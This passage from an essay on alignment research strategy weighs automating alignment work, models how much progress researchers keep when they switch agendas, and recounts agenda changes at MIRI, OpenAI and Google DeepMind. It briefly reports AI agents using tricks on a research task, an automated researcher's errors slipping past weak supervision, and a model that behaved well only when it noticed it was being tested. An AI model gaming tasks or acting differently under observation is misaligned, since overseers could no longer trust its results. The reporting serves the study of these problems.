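The evidence is thin because it comes from five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. When the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model spent its $3,000 in just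 over two days and failed in much the same way. The researchers plan to repeat the work with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the result could change quickly.

AI has gone much further in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The same model was behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge them. A Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement is true, so people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended and whether it matters.

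Even with those reservations, AI could considerably shorten some theoretical work on alignment. If AI could do the test cases in the imagined theory project in a month and the proof in another, the serial depth would fall from six years to two years and two months. Nearly all of that time would go to choosing the definition, which no computer can score. That choice might also get faster, because a theorist who can see within weeks what follows from a definition will find out sooner if it is wrong.

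### Leaving conceptual work to later systems

Some researchers conclude that people should leave most of the hard theory to AI. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, argued in 2022 for a "minimal viable product" of alignment, meaning an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research better and faster than people. People would need to align only that system, which would then help align its successors. Nesov's suggestion that AIs could take up unfinished agendas also supports leaving theory to AI.

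The best argument for this view is that a future AI could think much faster than people. Suppose a theory needs ten years of human thinking. An AI that thinks twenty times as fast would finish it in six months, or in 3.6 months if people had already done four of the ten years. Four years of a theorist's career would have saved about ten weeks, and the theorist might have done more good by making sure that the first such AI was trustworthy. The earlier work would determine whether the AI finished in time only if the AI had between 3.6 and six months to work. If the AI were only twice as fast as a person, the same four years of work would save two years.

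Supporters can also say that checking an idea is usually easier than having it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught many of the same faults as the human experts, but gave trivial faults as much weight as serious ones. Both of the papers under review were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

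Others think people need to do much of the conceptual work first, because otherwise they will not know what to ask for or whether they have got it. John Wentworth argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that the user's own understanding of the problem would be the main bottleneck. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors pass unnoticed.

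The experiments give this worry some support. Wen and colleagues could catch the agents' tricks because they had the correct labels and knew what a real solution should involve. If an AI proposed a new definition of what it means for a system to have a goal, there would be no labels to check it against. The experts who graded the two papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions, and people who had left the theory to AI would lack that preparation.

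Human judgement also takes calendar time. Suppose the theory that takes an AI six months has ten steps, and people need a month to assess each step before the AI can safely build on it. The work then takes 16 months, and a faster AI could remove at most six of them. People who already understood the subject might need only a week per step. Four years of preparation could therefore save more time here than in the first calculation, because it shortens the part that the AI cannot speed up.

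The two views have much in common. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to AI so that people have more time for vaguer and riskier ideas. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), hopes that automating experimental work will make it easier to automate conceptual work safely. Wen and colleagues think a weak-to-strong method that worked in general could provide a route to this, by training AI systems to assess research for which nobody has a score. So far they have tried only one method at production scale, and it made no clear difference.

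The case for leaving all conceptual work to AI is weaker than the case for automating experiments. No experiment has yet shown that AI systems can make progress on open-ended questions, or that people or other AI systems can recognise that progress. Recent mathematics makes it more plausible that AI systems can make such progress, but computer-checked proofs do little to show that anyone could recognise it. Until there is better evidence, the most valuable theory for people to work on is whatever would help them tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. They would need it as much to finish the work themselves as to supervise an AI.

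The method Kirgis and colleagues used could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could give an AI the central question of an unpublished paper in alignment theory, then ask the paper's authors and capable outsiders to grade several answers of varying quality. If the outsiders, perhaps with AI assistance, could identify the good answers as reliably as the authors, years of prior work on the theory would matter less for judging it.

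## What a change of agenda destroys

Premise 3 is that carry-over is low, meaning that a pivot discards most of the serial progress made. How much carries over depends on the kind of progress. A theorem is still true after its author changes agendas, but her suspicion that it starts from the wrong definition may be lost if she never wrote it down.

### What researchers lose and what they keep

Half-formed concepts are the easiest thing to lose. A theorist three years into an agenda may have rejected four definitions and have a good sense of what a fifth would need, but be unable to state it and have nothing to publish yet. If she works on something else for two years, she will probably remember that the four definitions failed but forget many of the reasons.

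Experimenters depend on know-how that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and all those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

Better records would help, but people can't record what they fail to notice. In the 1980s the United States made a material code-named Fogbank for nuclear warheads. When it needed more some years later, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Engineers spent years recreating the material. They eventually found that the process had relied on an impurity, and that the original staff had not known it mattered.

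Colleagues also lose something when a team breaks up. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied researchers who had co-authored papers with 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The loss after a pivot should be smaller, since a colleague who has changed agendas can still answer questions.

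General skills and some equipment remain useful after a change of agenda. Someone who has learned to write proofs or train neural networks can use that skill on any agenda that needs it. Even highly specialised equipment can sometimes be reused. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) mentions two particle-physics laboratories, DESY in Germany and SLAC in California, that now use accelerators to produce intense light for research in many other sciences. The study followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that those with more varied knowledge and collaborators changed research areas more. It tracked how their attention shifted between areas, so it does not show how much of their earlier work remained useful.

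Negative results also survive a change of agenda if somebody records them. A researcher who knows that a method failed, and why, can avoid similar methods on her next agenda. Others will repeat the failure unless she publishes it.

The table separates what helps the researcher on a new agenda from what helps anyone who continues the old one. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Product of the old agenda | Use to the researcher on a new agenda | Use to someone who continues the old one |
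|---|---|---|
| Half-formed concepts | Little, unless the new problem needs them | Almost none until someone writes them down |
| Unwritten know-how | Some, if the methods are similar | Little without access to the people who have it |
| A team used to working together | A lot, if it moves as a group | None once its members have scattered |
| General skills | Nearly all | None, because they leave with the researcher |
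| Software, data and equipment | Varies with how similar the experiments are | A lot, if somebody maintains them |
| Negative results | Some, because they rule out related methods | A lot, if the researcher published them |

The last column shows the largest losses for work that is hard to hand over in writing, such as the theory of agency. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for the same theoretical agendas that best fit premise 1.

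### A researcher who leaves and an agenda that ends

When one person leaves an agenda, it can continue without interruption if someone else takes over. Suppose a founder leaves after four years of serial progress. A successor needs a year to get up to speed and can recover three quarters of the progress from papers and notes. The agenda then loses 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 years. If the successor is a colleague who already knows the work well, the agenda loses only what the founder alone understood. If nobody takes over, all four years may be wasted, except for whatever proves useful elsewhere.

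Studies of careers usually track the person, but the argument about serial time is mainly about the agenda. A theorist might spend four years on a clean result, publish it, and then move to a field where it is useless. She loses that progress, but her former colleagues lose very little because the paper gives them everything they need. Another researcher might take a valuable intuition to a new agenda and leave nothing usable behind.

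A field can also continue after researchers stop pursuing a particular agenda. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that after an eminent life scientist died, former collaborators published less in the scientist's field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, but they drew on a different body of earlier work. The field was thriving, but the newcomers mostly did not continue the scientist's work from where it had stopped.

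How soon someone resumes the work therefore depends heavily on the number of possible successors. Someone may take over within months in a field with hundreds of people, but a theory with three experts could wait for years, as Mendel's laws did. If AI systems can take up unfinished agendas, as Nesov suggests, there will be more possible successors.

### A model of repeated pivots

Changing agendas once delays a result by a fixed amount, but changing repeatedly can prevent the result from ever being reached. The following model illustrates how this can happen and is not meant as an estimate.

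Suppose a researcher pivots every L years and each time spends r years on ramp-up. For the rest of the period she gains one year of serial depth per year. Let d be the depth she has reached just before a pivot, and c the carry-over. She starts the next agenda with c × d, so just before the following pivot she has

d(next) = c × d + (L − r).

Her depth stops increasing once each pivot discards as much as she gains between pivots. That happens when (1 − c) × d equals L − r, which gives a ceiling of

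(L − r) / (1 − c).

Suppose a researcher pivots every two years and spends the first six months on each agenda ramping up. If half of her accumulated progress carries over at each pivot, her depth before successive pivots is 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 and 2.81 years, and it never exceeds 3. She will therefore never solve a problem that requires a depth of 5 years. If 80 per cent carries over, her depth can approach 7.5 years, and she solves the problem after about 10 years. A colleague who never pivots solves it in 5.5 years, including the initial ramp-up.

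| Carry-over | Ceiling with a pivot every 2 years | Time to reach depth 5 | Ceiling with a pivot every 4 years | Time to reach depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 years | Never | 3.5 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 3 years | Never | 7 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.8 | 7.5 years | 10 years | 17.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.9 | 15 years | 7.8 years | 35 years | 6.4 years |
| 1 | None | 7 years | None | 6 years |

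If she pivots every two years, she has to keep more than 70 per cent of her progress at each pivot to solve the problem at all, while if she pivots every four years, keeping 50 per cent is more than enough. If she pivots only once, after two years, and keeps half of her progress, she finishes a year and three months later than the colleague who never pivoted.

The conclusion that the researcher never solves the problem depends on an assumption about what survives a pivot. In the model, each pivot discards the same share of everything she still has, so with a carry-over of a half, only a sixteenth of the first agenda's progress survives four pivots. But a programming tool that survived one pivot might well survive the next. Suppose half of each agenda's progress is permanently useful and the other half disappears at the first pivot. The researcher then gains nine months of lasting progress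 with each agenda and solves the problem in just under 12 years. This is more than twice as long as her colleague takes, but her progress no longer has a ceiling.

The model leaves out every good reason to change agendas, because it treats all agendas as equally promising and makes the researcher switch on a fixed schedule, whatever she has found. It also assumes that depth on one agenda can count as depth on another, which makes sense only if both are attempts at the same underlying problem.

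### The pivot penalty

Nobody has measured carry-over directly. The closest large-scale evidence concerns citations. The best-known study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, Nature, 2025), analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. It uses "pivot" for any paper that differs from its author's recent work, whether or not the author gave anything up to write it.

To measure the difference, they counted how often a paper cited each journal and did the same for everything its author had published in the previous three years. If u and v are the two lists of counts, the pivot size is

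1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Pivot size is 0 if an author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the author cites none of the same journals. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally often and now cites B and C equally often has a pivot size of 0.5. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the authors' pivot sizes.

Three papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had modelled crime patterns and then forecast the spread of COVID-19 had a pivot size of 0.95. Another, who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine, scored 0.51. A third, who had already studied a related coronavirus and viruses in bats, scored 0.18.

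Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. Ordinary papers show the same pattern. The average paper with a very small pivot ranked in the 58th percentile for citations, compared with the 36th for the average paper with a very large one.

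The penalty appeared in 93.5 per cent of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and it grew over time in most of them. Papers that made large pivots were also harder to publish. Almost all preprints with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal or another formal outlet within five years, but only about two thirds of those with the largest did.

### How much of the penalty comes from moving

Researchers who move far from their earlier work may differ from those who stay: they may have less funding, or be leaving because that work went badly. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same researcher. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025), a researcher's low-pivot papers were 2.1 per cent more likely to be hits, and their high-pivot papers were 1.8 per cent less likely.

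The figures of 2.1 and 1.8 must be percentage points, because their sum is close to a result in the study's supplement, where a regression on papers by the same researcher gives a drop of about 4 points between a pivot size of 0 and a pivot size of 1. If they were ordinary percentages, the effect would be negligible, since 2 per cent of a 5 per cent chance is only a tenth of a percentage point. Among all papers, the gap between the smallest and largest pivots was 5.2 points, so most of it remains when researchers are compared with themselves. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, the drop shrank from 7.5 points to 4.1, a larger reduction that still leaves more than half.

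Part of the remainder may come from reputation, since people who know an author's earlier work may miss a paper published somewhere they don't usually look. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal, the drop was still about 3 points. They found a penalty at every career stage, which ranged from 5 points for researchers in their first three years to 3 points for those with at least ten years' experience, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

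The penalty among beginners is a problem for premise 3, because they have little serial progress to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty even earlier, in admissions to doctoral programmes, for applicants who wanted to change disciplines. They had not yet built up the expertise or reputation that an established scientist gives up. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. There is suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. Applicants changing disciplines may lack training, or admissions committees may doubt that they fit in. Either would cause a penalty without destroying any progress, so some of the penalty for experienced researchers probably has the same causes.

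### Researchers whom events pushed or pulled

Even a comparison within one career cannot show that changing direction causes fewer hits, because a researcher might change direction in a bad year. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events outside researchers' control that made them change direction, such as the retraction of a paper they had been relying on.

One study compared 164,988 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 papers before its retraction, but had not written it, with 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. The two groups had similar publication records before the retraction. Afterward, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.025 more than the second group's, and its hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points more. Among the 18,505 researchers who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, the differences were 0.037 in pivot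 size and 0.7 percentage points in hit rate.

These are small moves. A paper in a broad field that is new to its author typically has a pivot size of about 0.7 instead of 0.5, a difference about eight times the average shift caused by a retraction. Scaled up to a complete change of direction, the results imply a fall of 16 to 19 points, at least four times what ordinary comparisons within a career suggest. The gap may arise because people who choose to move pick a good time and destination, whereas a retraction gives them no choice. But a retraction can also lower citations in other ways, such as by making readers distrust the whole topic, and the scaled-up figures include those losses in the estimated effect of moving.

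A smaller test in psychology shows how serious this problem can be. In 2015 a large project reported that 64 of 100 psychology findings failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues identified 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies. These researchers' pivot size rose by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Scaled up to a complete change of direction, that would be a fall of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Either the estimate is very noisy or the failed replications hurt these researchers in ways other than by making them change direction.

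The retraction study helps with one part of the argument. Premise 3 is easiest to accept if the abandoned agenda was a good one, but these researchers still seem to have lost something by moving away from work that had turned out to be unreliable. Leaving a failed agenda can therefore be the right decision even when it sets researchers back.

The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new subject rather than forcing them out of an old one. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. They rated each paper by how often its journal had published highly cited work in the past, because the papers were too recent to judge by their own citations. COVID-19 papers rated above average, but the further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the lower their papers rated. This decline also appeared when comparing papers by the same researcher.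 It fits the history of the COVID-19 vaccines, which built on years of earlier work.

However, the pattern appeared in only about 60 per cent of fields among COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90 per cent among other papers from that year. Some fields had as few as 20 papers on the virus, so chance may explain part of the difference. A sufficiently new and important problem may also reduce the penalty, because nobody has much of a head start on it.

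Neither collaborators nor funding removed the penalty. COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was normal in their fields, and an unusual number of those authors had never worked together. Larger teams and teams with new members did better overall, but within every kind of team, papers with larger pivots did worse. Papers with large pivots were also much less likely to acknowledge a grant, presumably because most grants pay for a particular plan, but the penalty appeared with or without one.

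### From citations to years of progress

Hill and colleagues measured how far a paper was from its author's earlier work and how many others cited it. They did not measure how many years of serial progress the author lost. A paper could attract few citations because its author was still learning, because readers did not know the author, or because the question was unfashionable. Only the first reason resembles a loss of depth, and even then, a hit rate that falls by half does not mean that half of the author's progress carried over.

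Distance between journals is also a poor guide to distance between alignment agendas. A theorist could replace every concept she uses while citing the same conferences as before. Conversely, a computer scientist may seem to have moved without changing anything, because databases often treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. Hill and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why three small areas of computing showed no penalty when the larger areas did.

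An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which organises public reviews of research, questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields and still found the penalty. The evaluator also suggested that the rewards for moving might arrive late, but Hill and colleagues got similar results when they counted citations over two, five and ten years. The evaluator also thought the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving.

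Longer citation windows only partly address the point about timing, because they follow the same papers for longer, and the rewards of a move might come in the author's fifth paper on the new subject. The measure would probably not register that paper as a pivot, because it compares each paper with the author's previous three years of work, most of which would by then be on the new subject. Dashun Wang, one of the study's lead authors, told Physics World that changing direction is a disadvantage "at least initially". In the model, a disadvantage that disappears after two years looks like ramp-up, and one that persists looks like low carry-over. The study's results cannot show which of these occurs, and Hill and colleagues left sequences of pivots to future work.

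A more direct test would measure how much sooner researchers who switch from a related agenda reach a given result than equally experienced researchers who come from an unrelated field. The difference would be a rough estimate of how much progress the first group kept. If there were no difference, nothing specific to the old agenda would have carried over. In alignment, the groups would be small and people would disagree about which results are equivalent, but data from even twenty careers would be better evidence than citations.

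### When changing direction goes with better work

In machine learning, researchers did worse by keeping their agendas. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs, and the field soon turned to deep learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. For each year, they scored how closely a researcher's new papers resembled the earlier ones, from 0 to 100.

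Before 2013, the score had no clear relationship with citations. Afterwards, researchers whose papers were 10 points more similar to their earlier work ranked about 2 percentile points lower for citations, but published about 0.3 more papers a year. Those who had been most successful before the change adapted more slowly, and kept using the expertise that had given them their advantage as it lost value.

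A researcher can lose depth without pivoting if her field changes around her. The model leaves this out because, under its assumptions, a researcher who stays keeps all her depth. Alignment researchers face this risk whenever AI companies adopt a new way of building AI models, since an explanation of how the old ones worked may not fit the new ones.

The result has limits. Bao and colleagues included only papers at the leading conferences, so the citation results leave out anyone who tried deep learning and had nothing accepted that year. They also counted people as moving if they applied deep learning to a problem they had studied for years, although such people kept much of what they knew. Finally, deep learning turned out to be a success, which nobody could be sure of in 2013. Researchers who had moved to an approach that faded would have gained less.

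Evidence from whole careers is mixed. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) examined 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by shared references and measured how often consecutive papers belonged to different topics. The most productive physicists switched less than others during roughly the first twelve years of their careers, and more than others later. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage.

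Scientists can switch topics without abandoning any of them. Most of the physicists had only a few main topics, and recent generations had about as many as earlier ones but alternated between them more. A physicist who returns to a topic every other year can retain the know-how and perhaps use one topic to make progress on the other. Wiles similarly repaired his proof with an approach he had dropped three years earlier. The direction of cause is also uncertain. As Zeng and colleagues point out, young scientists might switch often because their first problem was too hard for them to produce anything.

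Timing also seems to matter. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) used data on 20,040 scientists, as well as on artists and film directors, to study hot streaks, periods when someone produces a series of unusually successful works. Scientists tended to spread their work over more topics than usual before a hot streak and to concentrate on fewer once it began.

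Exploration followed by focus raised a scientist's chance of starting a hot streak by 19 per cent compared with random timing. Either one alone lowered the chance. The chemist John Fenn, for example, worked on many subjects before he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a way of preparing large molecules for weighing. This work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize.

These are correlations, and some scientists may have become focused because they had already found something promising. Still, the pattern suggests that a few early pivots are much less harmful than pivoting throughout a career. In the model, too, the researcher who keeps half of her progress solves the problem with a depth of 5 years in about eight and a half years if she pivots after two years and again after four, and then stays, but she never solves it if she continues to pivot every two years.

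Funders can influence how long people stay and whether they are free to leave. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people instead of projects, usually for at least five years, and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health had shorter review cycles and specified in advance what the scientist should deliver. Scientists with Hughes funding produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary grants, but they also had more failures and explored more new subjects.

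The Hughes scientists had several years of secure funding ahead of them when they changed direction, so they had time to learn a new area and still make progress in it. Someone who changes agendas because she expects only two more years of useful work may not have time for both. The comparison does not isolate the effect of time, though, because Hughes funding also brings freedom, prestige and often more money.

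## How often alignment agendas are dropped, and why

Premise 4 is that urgency makes researchers change agendas often. Testing it requires knowing how often researchers drop an agenda, and whether they would have kept it if they had expected powerful AI to arrive twenty years later. Several alignment groups have published their reasons for changing course, which give at least a partial answer.

### MIRI, 2013 to 2026

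From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations. In April 2017, its *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff had come to expect human-level AI sooner, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without major new ideas. The change was modest, and they still thought it fairly likely that such AI would not exist by 2035. But they said shorter timelines changed which research could be useful in time, and made it more likely that the first such systems would resemble existing machine learning. They also said they had already been moving in this direction for other reasons.

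MIRI then began new research directions that involved more engineering. According to MIRI (2017), it meant to pursue these alongside agent foundations rather than as a replacement. Even so, the older work probably lost some attention. Soares rated each area's public progress every year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The study of how to reason about unproven mathematical claims scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, but he predicted only 2 for 2017, partly because of how many hours he expected researchers to spend on it. An agenda can lose serial progress this way without anyone announcing that they have left it.

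In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to find foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the theory. Donors had given MIRI more than $6 million that year, so lack of money was not the problem.

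Part of the reason, Soares wrote, was that the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left. This makes it hard to tell how much the decision was due to urgency and how much to disappointing results. Suppose a project has completed a tenth of its work in three years. At that pace it needs another 27 years, which is too long if the deadline is 2035 but acceptable if it is 2055.

Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began different experiments. People outside MIRI could do little to continue it, because MIRI had kept most of the work private. Its leaders had worried that publishing might speed up AI development, and they didn't want researchers to have to weigh that risk for every result. Secrecy may also have slowed the research. Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's agent foundations team, later wrote that private research lacks the feedback that public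 research gets, though he noted that some colleagues disagreed.

MIRI had no other agenda ready. Its leaders spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, and in 2023 they chose policy and public communication. In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons. The leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than the leaders expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of the leaders more than expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years until human-level AI.

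The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024, eleven years after MIRI made the subject its focus. MIRI's newsletter explained that AI had advanced quickly and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI gives urgency as its reason more clearly than any other group in the cases below.

Even here, a later deadline might not have saved the team. Bourgon mentioned that Soares and Yudkowsky did not think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to smarter people. In the comments on MIRI's (2024) newsletter, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI development would stop supporting research that people could do during the halt. Someone replied on MIRI's behalf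 that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. That is partly a judgement about the agenda, which more time would not necessarily have changed.

MIRI's turn to policy also differs from the earlier pivots because MIRI hopes to postpone the deadline. If governments agreed to halt frontier AI for twenty years, every long agenda would gain twenty years of serial time, including the one MIRI had stopped funding. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, supported some of the policy work but disagreed with the overall choice. She thought MIRI had more to offer through research in the medium and long term, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. Stewart, who edits the newsletter, reported in April 2024 that Thiergart was building a team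 of five to eight people to work on the technical side of regulation.

MIRI has continued in this direction. In June 2026 it was promoting a documentary and a news service whose daily commentary on AI covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction (MIRI, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, 2026).

### OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superhuman AI within four years, using a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Following Leike's idea of a minimal viable product, the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and run it at very large scale.

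Urgency influenced the choice of goal, since OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, but it does not explain why the team lasted only ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that share. His half-dozen anonymous sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Most said the problem grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

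Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company rushing to release products is also under time pressure, but that is different from researchers concluding that their agenda is too slow for the deadline. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by stressing rigorous testing and close feedback. Kahn interpreted this as placing much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theory for future ones. So the company may also have changed its mind about which safety work was most useful, although neither Altman nor Brockman gave this as the reason for closing the team.

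Part of the Superalignment team's agenda has continued at Anthropic since the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and said he would "continue the superalignment mission" there, according to Fortune (2024). He listed scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research as his new team's subjects. In December 2023, the Superalignment team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, nine AI agents worked on the same problem. The four years that OpenAI originally allowed for the plan do not end until July 2027.

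OpenAI's decision therefore set back serial progress less than it appeared from the headlines. The people who changed employer had to rebuild their team and tools, and those who stayed may have moved to unrelated work. But the same person continued to direct the research, and the published method remained almost entirely intact.

### Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2024 to 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate the concepts a language model stores. They hoped to produce a readable description of whatever was happening inside a model. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the results against, so the researchers measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the model's internal activity from a few concepts at a time. They improved that score but could not tell what the improvement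 meant. They say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would work.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then chose a practical task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. Some requests used tricks for getting past a model's safety training, and the final test included tricks absent from the detectors' training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used about twenty of the autoencoder's concepts learned the familiar examples but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

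This result alone would not have made the team change course, but other groups had found similar weaknesses in other uses. In 2025 the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and the reasons Smith and colleagues gave were all based on evidence. They kept using the method to explore unexplained behaviour, as it had helped them notice misleading patterns in their own data. They were also open to resuming the research, because they found it very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Lowering the priority of one method is arguably not a pivot, since the team was still trying to understand how models work internally.

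The team's real pivot, away from complete reverse-engineering, came at the end of the year. The team cited disappointing progress and new behaviour that it could now study, such as models acting differently when they noticed they were being tested. In a recent case at Anthropic, a new model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero in tests, but it rose to about 8 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, using a simple technique that needed only one pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda (2025) used this example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for work that researchers can check on today's models.

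Timelines were a secondary reason for the change. The team thinks powerful AI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it especially values work with results in that period. But it says short feedback loops would matter even if such AI were 20 years away, because research with frequent tests makes faster progress. So by its own account, the team would probably have made much the same change if it had expected more time. It also says its skills and tools transferred well to the new problems.

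Other researchers have kept developing sparse autoencoders since the DeepMind team set them aside. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes a new kind that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Researchers who kept long agendas

The agent foundations researchers kept working on the same subject after MIRI stopped employing them. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that he expected to continue, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main question is when an AI that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is close to the problem of stable self-improvement, which Yudkowsky considered the main obstacle in 2013. The agenda had therefore lasted more than a decade, through two changes of priority at MIRI, where it began.

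When an organisation changes agendas, it can delay even the researchers who want to keep theirs. Demski kept his, but much of his research time in the first half of 2024 went into discussions about the team's future, and later into applying for grants and looking for a job. More than a month after leaving, he had no funding and was asking readers for monthly donations. Other former members also struggled to get funding at first. According to a comment on MIRI's newsletter, a new organisation applied for money on behalf of several of them but received relatively little.

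Another commenter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team. The commenter thought the theory might be critical and should be ready for a period when AI could help with the research, which is essentially Nesov's reason for continuing long agendas under short timelines. But after talking to the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave the personal view that the team was clearly a good investment at the time and that its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency (MIRI, 2025).

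ARC has kept its agenda even though its founder, Paul Christiano, left for a while. Its researchers published a report on eliciting latent knowledge in 2021 and a paper on heuristic arguments in 2022. Heuristic arguments give provisional reasons to expect a mathematical statement to be true without proving it. The search for mechanistic explanations of neural networks grew out of that work. Christiano went to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, while Jacob Hilton and others continued the research. Christiano returned in 2026, although he thinks the most ambitious version of the agenda is unlikely to succeed.

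Vanessa Kosoy's agenda has also lasted for years. In 2018 she set out a plan to build a mathematical theory of agents based on learning theory, which studies what a system can learn from a given amount of data. In 2020 she and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning when none of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly true. MIRI named infra-Bayesianism among its most interesting public work of the year in the same update that announced the failure of its main project. Kosoy published another account of her progress in 2023.

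Singular learning theory is younger as an alignment agenda. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the mathematics, which relates a learning system's behaviour to the geometry of its possible solutions. Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023, uses it to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training, and its researchers still advocated this approach in 2025. Two years is too short to show persistence on a long agenda, but the work does show that people were willing to start one when many of their colleagues already expected powerful AI within a decade.

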